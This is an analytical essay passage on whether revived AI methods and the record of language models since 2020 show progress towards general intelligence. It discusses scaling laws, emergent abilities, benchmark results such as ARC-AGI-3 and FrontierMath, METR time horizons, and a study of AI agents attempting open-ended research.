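If recovery means matching the best competing methods on the same task, the cases fall into three groups.

| Outcome | Cases | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| More resources were nearly enough | Plain networks on digits (2010); convolutional networks on photographs (2023) | Warped training images did part of the work on digits; the convolutional design was recent |
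| More resources and a changed method | The 1989 digit reader; self-play, from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero; evolution strategies for improving language models | The core idea survived, but other people's inventions did much of the work |
| No recovery so far | Word counting as a language model; plain networks on varied photographs; evolution strategies for pretraining | Plain networks and evolution strategies might improve with larger budgets |

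Wu's method doesn't fit the table well because it needed better implementation and complementary methods more than it needed compute. The 1989 digit reader also fits imperfectly, because Karpathy improved it but didn't test it against modern systems.

The table does not show how often revived methods succeed, because researchers choose to revive the methods they expect to work and are more likely to publish successes than failures. For example, suppose researchers revive 100 old methods and 10 succeed. If they publish nine of the 10 successes and nine of the 90 failures, the published success rate will be 50%, although the true rate is 10%.

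Failed revivals go unpublished partly because they are hard to interpret. If an old method does badly on a modern computer, a reviewer can ask whether the researcher chose poor settings or misunderstood the original program, and the answer is seldom interesting enough to justify months of extra work. The failures in the table were published for other reasons. Infini-gram was useful for searching and analysing text, and Bachmann's group was studying why designs such as convolution help. Pollack and Blair mentioned the lack of breakthroughs in other games only to explain the one success.

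These cases show that a method can fail for lack of resources, since a few methods recovered when little besides resources changed. They don't show how often this happens, and most involve neural networks, where extra compute has an obvious use. They also concern narrow tasks such as reading digits or playing Go, so a recovery shows that people misjudged the method for that task, not that it leads to general intelligence.

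A fairer sample would consist of methods that nobody had picked for promise, such as every learning method presented at one conference in 1990. Researchers could agree on the core idea of each, give all of them the same modern budget and the same effort at tuning, and publish every result. Karpathy's laptop finished a three-day job in 90 seconds, which suggests that the computing for most re-runs would cost little. Most of the money would go to the skilled people needed to make each old program work as well as its inventors would have.

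## Whether language models' record since 2020 shows progress towards general intelligence

Deep Blue is a reason for caution about treating steady improvement as progress towards general intelligence. IBM's machine had 480 special chess chips and could examine up to 200 million positions a second. Garry Kasparov beat it in 1996. IBM then roughly doubled its speed and improved how it judged positions, and it won the rematch in 1997. Chess had something like a scaling law. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that looking one move further ahead added roughly 200 rating points, enough to win about three games in four. Extending that trend could have predicted a machine champion. But the trend had no bearing on other tasks, because only the search through chess positions was growing, and Deep Blue could not have played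 checkers even if it had been a thousand times faster.

Unlike Deep Blue, a single language model does many jobs. But it could have learned thousands of separate skills, each from its own examples. It would be better evidence of generality if the training also improved the model at tasks nobody prepared it for, and at work that no program can grade.

### What falling loss does for ability

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that no law connects loss with what a model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked for such laws in another group's results on 46 language tasks. For each task, they checked whether scores closely followed a simple formula:

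score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted to that task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted well. On the rest, scores got worse as loss fell, rose and then dropped, jumped late, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extend.

This finding is about forecasts, so larger models may still do well on the other 61%. If every small model guesses at random, researchers have no trend to extend, even if a large model later masters the task. The pattern also depends on the details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in another's.

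Some of the irregularity comes from the tests themselves. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on a school science test varied by 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved versions of a one-billion-parameter model. Forecasts were less accurate for benchmarks with more of this variation. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), the source of the results on the 46 tasks, predicted average performance from loss and left individual tasks to future work. An average helps a developer decide which model to build, but general intelligence requires particular abilities, including those that are hardest to forecast.

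Training data matter a great deal. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved versions of mostly small models. Models trained on the same data to the same loss had similar losses on test questions, even when their designs were very different. For example, changing the data affected loss far more than changing the design when the researchers trained a Transformer and a Mamba network, each with about 420 million parameters. After training on educational web pages, their losses on the right answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, were 2.24 and 2.14. After training on general web text, they were 5.33 and 5.04.

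Lourie's later study of small-scale experiments relied on a broader form of this rule that covers capabilities instead of losses. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because Mayilvahanan's group measured how much probability a model assigned to the right answer, not whether it chose that answer. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on a hard science test, although its loss on the test followed the fitted curve. The rule also covers only standard pretraining, and developers now train their models much further after that stage.

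Even so, more search made Deep Blue better only at chess, whereas lower loss makes a language model better at whatever its training text covers, and developers can broaden that text. But we can't infer from lower loss how well the model will do on something the text doesn't cover.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked but which appeared suddenly above a certain size. If abilities appear suddenly, a smooth loss curve is of little use for predicting them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the models.

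Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the model gets credit only when all five digits are right, its score is *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59. The model improves smoothly, but its score stays near zero at first and then rises sharply.

However, a smoothly improving score can hide a real jump in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) criticised the Brier score, one of Schaeffer's replacement measures. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. On questions with four options, a model that gives all the probability to one option at random averages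 1.5, while a model that gives each option a quarter scores 0.75. The second score is much better, but neither model is better than chance at identifying the right answer. Du's group found that some abilities stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a threshold, whichever measure they used.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that partly supports both the view that abilities appear suddenly as models grow and the view that they improve gradually. They trained hundreds of small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Networks of the same size, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of their examples, mostly either learned to handle the longer sums or failed. As the networks grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trains one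 network at each size will often see a sudden jump, because one run failed and the next succeeded. Those networks do differ in ability, but with different random starts the jump might have come at another size.

Researchers may also see fewer jumps in large collections of models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a comparison of more than 5,700 models on twelve benchmarks, none of which showed the sharp transition that Wei's group described. The comparison does not rule out jumps within one family of models, since combining many families could smooth them out.

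### Forecasts and what happened

Several predictions about what language models would be unable to do have proved wrong. For example, *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would be no smarter than GPT-2, and did not expect them to solve research-level mathematics problems. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said in a podcast interview that no model trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 language models could explain this correctly. These forecasts were useful because they named something that models would not do. By contrast, no result so far could have refuted the claim that scaling alone has virtually no chance of producing AGI.

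Predictions of rapid success have a mixed record too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, in which a model might by August complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. GPT-5 completed half of the tasks that take a little over two hours. Greenblatt found that progress had been somewhat faster than before, with the task length doubling about every 135 days instead of the historical 210, but without any very large jumps.

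Greenblatt then seems to have erred in the other direction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's account, the investigation found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The estimate relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, so it can't show whether benchmarks measure the right thing.

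The same month, the writer Ramez Naam reached a much less dramatic conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using records of work inside OpenAI and Google. He compared OpenAI's records with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025. He found that the length of real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario required. He argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail, and that real work is messier. His conclusion and METR's are compatible if models are improving quickly on tidy tasks and more slowly on messier ones.

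### Hard mathematics and unfamiliar games

The fastest recorded gains are on tests that seemed very difficult when researchers designed them. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But the errors can't explain most of the rise, since more than half of the original FrontierMath problems were sound and models had solved very little of Tier 4.

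This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only imitate simple reasoning. It is weaker evidence of generality, because a program can check the answers and developers can use similar problems for reinforcement learning. Ability also rises unevenly across subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, 2026) gives Astra a record ECI score of 170 for mathematics, but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

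ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of learning something new. It puts a system into a game without instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games. The best model scored 0.50% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game.

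| Harness | What Astra could carry forward | Best score | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chose to keep | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when it became too long | 99.9% | $18,817 |

Critics prefer the lower figure. They object, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), that the second harness is proprietary and rival developers can't use it. The lower figure is better for comparing companies, but the higher one is arguably better for judging what Astra can do, because the second harness preserved the model's own reasoning and did not supply the rules of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the same point about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning, while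 no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

Astra also learned efficiently, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of a game and wrote them down in its own shorthand. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so this result meets part of the definition in one kind of environment. ARC Prize still does not regard a high score as proof of AGI, because the games are closed worlds that behave the same way every time.

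Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, but scored only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, so near mastery of one sort of puzzle did not carry over to another. Six months later another model did very well on ARC-AGI-3, but the public games had been available since March, and developers could practise on similar ones. The published scores don't show how much of the gain came from practice and how much from a better general ability to learn.

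### The difference between half the time and nearly always

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, relayed the figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

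A manager who needs four successes in five should therefore give GPT-5 tasks less than a fifth as long as the headline figure suggests. For greater reliability, the tasks must be shorter still. With METR's type of curve, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls with length. The two published figures imply a β of about 0.8.

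| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and a few badly designed tasks could change them a lot. But they show how a model can do impressive work and still be unsafe to use unsupervised for anything important.

Both horizons have grown, so the gap between them is not evidence that progress has stopped. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for the best earlier model. The figures also suggest that GPT-5 could recover from some of its mistakes. If a 137-minute task were five and a half 25-minute tasks in a row, with an independent 80% chance of success on each, GPT-5 would finish only 29% of the time instead of 50%.

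By May 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again reported rapid improvement that was getting harder to measure. The evidence on long tasks is therefore becoming less reliable as it becomes more important to the argument about general intelligence.

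### Work without an answer key

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate what systems do in practice. Researchers usually allow little time or money for benchmark tasks, and they choose tasks they can specify exactly and mark automatically. Those two features also make a task convenient for reinforcement learning, which is why Ord worried that benchmarks may overstate progress on other work.

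Several of the same researchers tried to measure that other kind of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, which are models that can use software and carry out many steps by themselves. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

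The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. But neither agent answered its research question, and the researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and poorly chosen tests, and left more than half of their budgets unspent.

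AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human authors did. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. This suggests that today's models are better at recognising weak research than repairing it. If their criticism is accurate, developers could use it as a reward in training. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

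Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators, who study these systems closely, for predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance of a weak acceptance or better was 30%, so the rejections were no surprise. But most were too pessimistic about engineering, the part of research that a computer can check. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, which did not happen.

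Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped lead the study, had been sceptical about scaling for years. But AI reviewers also rejected the papers, and another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result reflects the models of mid-2026.

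Later evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, had just topped a widely used index of benchmark scores, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Mowshowitz's review of the other leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but it is consistent with training that rewarded clear answers to clear questions.

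### Whether this is still the approach of 2020

In 2020, developers tried to improve language models by training larger networks on more text. They still do that, but they now follow it with much more reinforcement learning. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and training rewards the chains that lead to correct results. Users can then get better answers by letting the model reason for longer.

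GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months before it, but Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 took less compute to train. Epoch thought that extra training after pretraining had temporarily become the more efficient way to improve models. This counts against the simplest version of the scaling view, in which ability follows from total training compute, but not against Kaplan's law, which concerns the loss of networks trained only to predict text.

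Toby Ord, who had already questioned the cost of scaling pretraining, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning scales even worse. He started from OpenAI's charts of its first reasoning model's results on AIME, an American school mathematics contest. With 100 times as much reasoning per question, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. Combining these slopes with other estimates, he worked out what it would take to match one step between generations of GPT:

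| Where developers spend the extra compute | Increase needed |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 times |
| Reasoning at the time of use | about 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1,000,000 times |

Reinforcement learning had still brought gains for little extra compute, because companies began with so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total used for training. Once it takes as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point, with perhaps one more tenfold increase possible before the added compute became large. After that, he expected most gains to come from longer reasoning, which companies must pay for every time someone uses the model.

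His calculation is rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its graphs and most of his evidence came from mathematics and programming. Khatri and colleagues have also shown that changes to the training recipe can raise the performance ceiling that reinforcement learning approaches. Scores on hard tests rose very quickly in the year after he wrote, which suggests that the method was not near its limit. But companies rarely publish how much compute they use for each kind of training, so outsiders can't tell whether reinforcement learning became more efficient, pretraining resumed its growth, or users paid for much longer reasoning.

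Longer reasoning makes a model more like Deep Blue, since both use more computation on each problem to find a better answer. But IBM's engineers had to supply the rules of chess and a way to score positions, and the system they built could only play chess. A reasoning model can use much the same procedure for a proof, a computer program or an unfamiliar game. It is weak at judging its own reasoning where training provided no clear signal of success, such as when choosing a research direction.

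Whether all this counts as one approach depends on how someone defined it in advance. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis relied on larger networks, but developers have needed more than that. Amodei's broader hypothesis already included training by reward, so he has a better claim to have described the present method beforehand.

### What would count against each view

Followers of Dreyfus can point out that scores on ARC-AGI-1 poorly predicted scores on ARC-AGI-3, and that the agents' skill at engineering did not make them good at choosing experiments. Their argument is weaker against language models than against the programs of the 1960s, because developers have extended one basic system to many kinds of task without writing a new program for each. Models would seriously weaken the argument if they repeatedly did well on new kinds of test that appeared after their training had ended and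 that developers had no chance to prepare them for.

Supporters of scaling can point to a wide range of gains over six years, including several that critics had ruled out, but they cannot credit these gains to model size alone. Their case would weaken if models improved faster at work that programs can mark than at other work. Researchers could test for this by repeating Kirgis's experiment on new unpublished papers with each generation of models. If benchmark scores kept rising for several generations while the papers still scored 1 or 2 out of 6, extra training would not be giving models research judgement.

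The failures of small language models in 2020 poorly predicted what larger ones could do, which gives some indirect support to the view that failed projects lacked resources. But developers changed their methods as well as their budgets, so this doesn't isolate the effect of resources. If a weakness persisted after large increases in compute and data, with the method unchanged, that would be evidence that resources were not the problem.

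Those who think a component is missing can cite unreliability on long tasks, poor judgement in research, and Astra's games, where keeping its earlier reasoning made a very large difference. The plain model seems to have lacked memory of recent experience, but engineers added it through software around the model, without a new theory of learning. Sutton would not accept saved reasoning as a substitute for weights that keep changing. He could test this by naming a job that people learn over several weeks and that, on his view, a model with notes could not learn. If such a model learned it anyway, changing weights would be unnecessary for that job.
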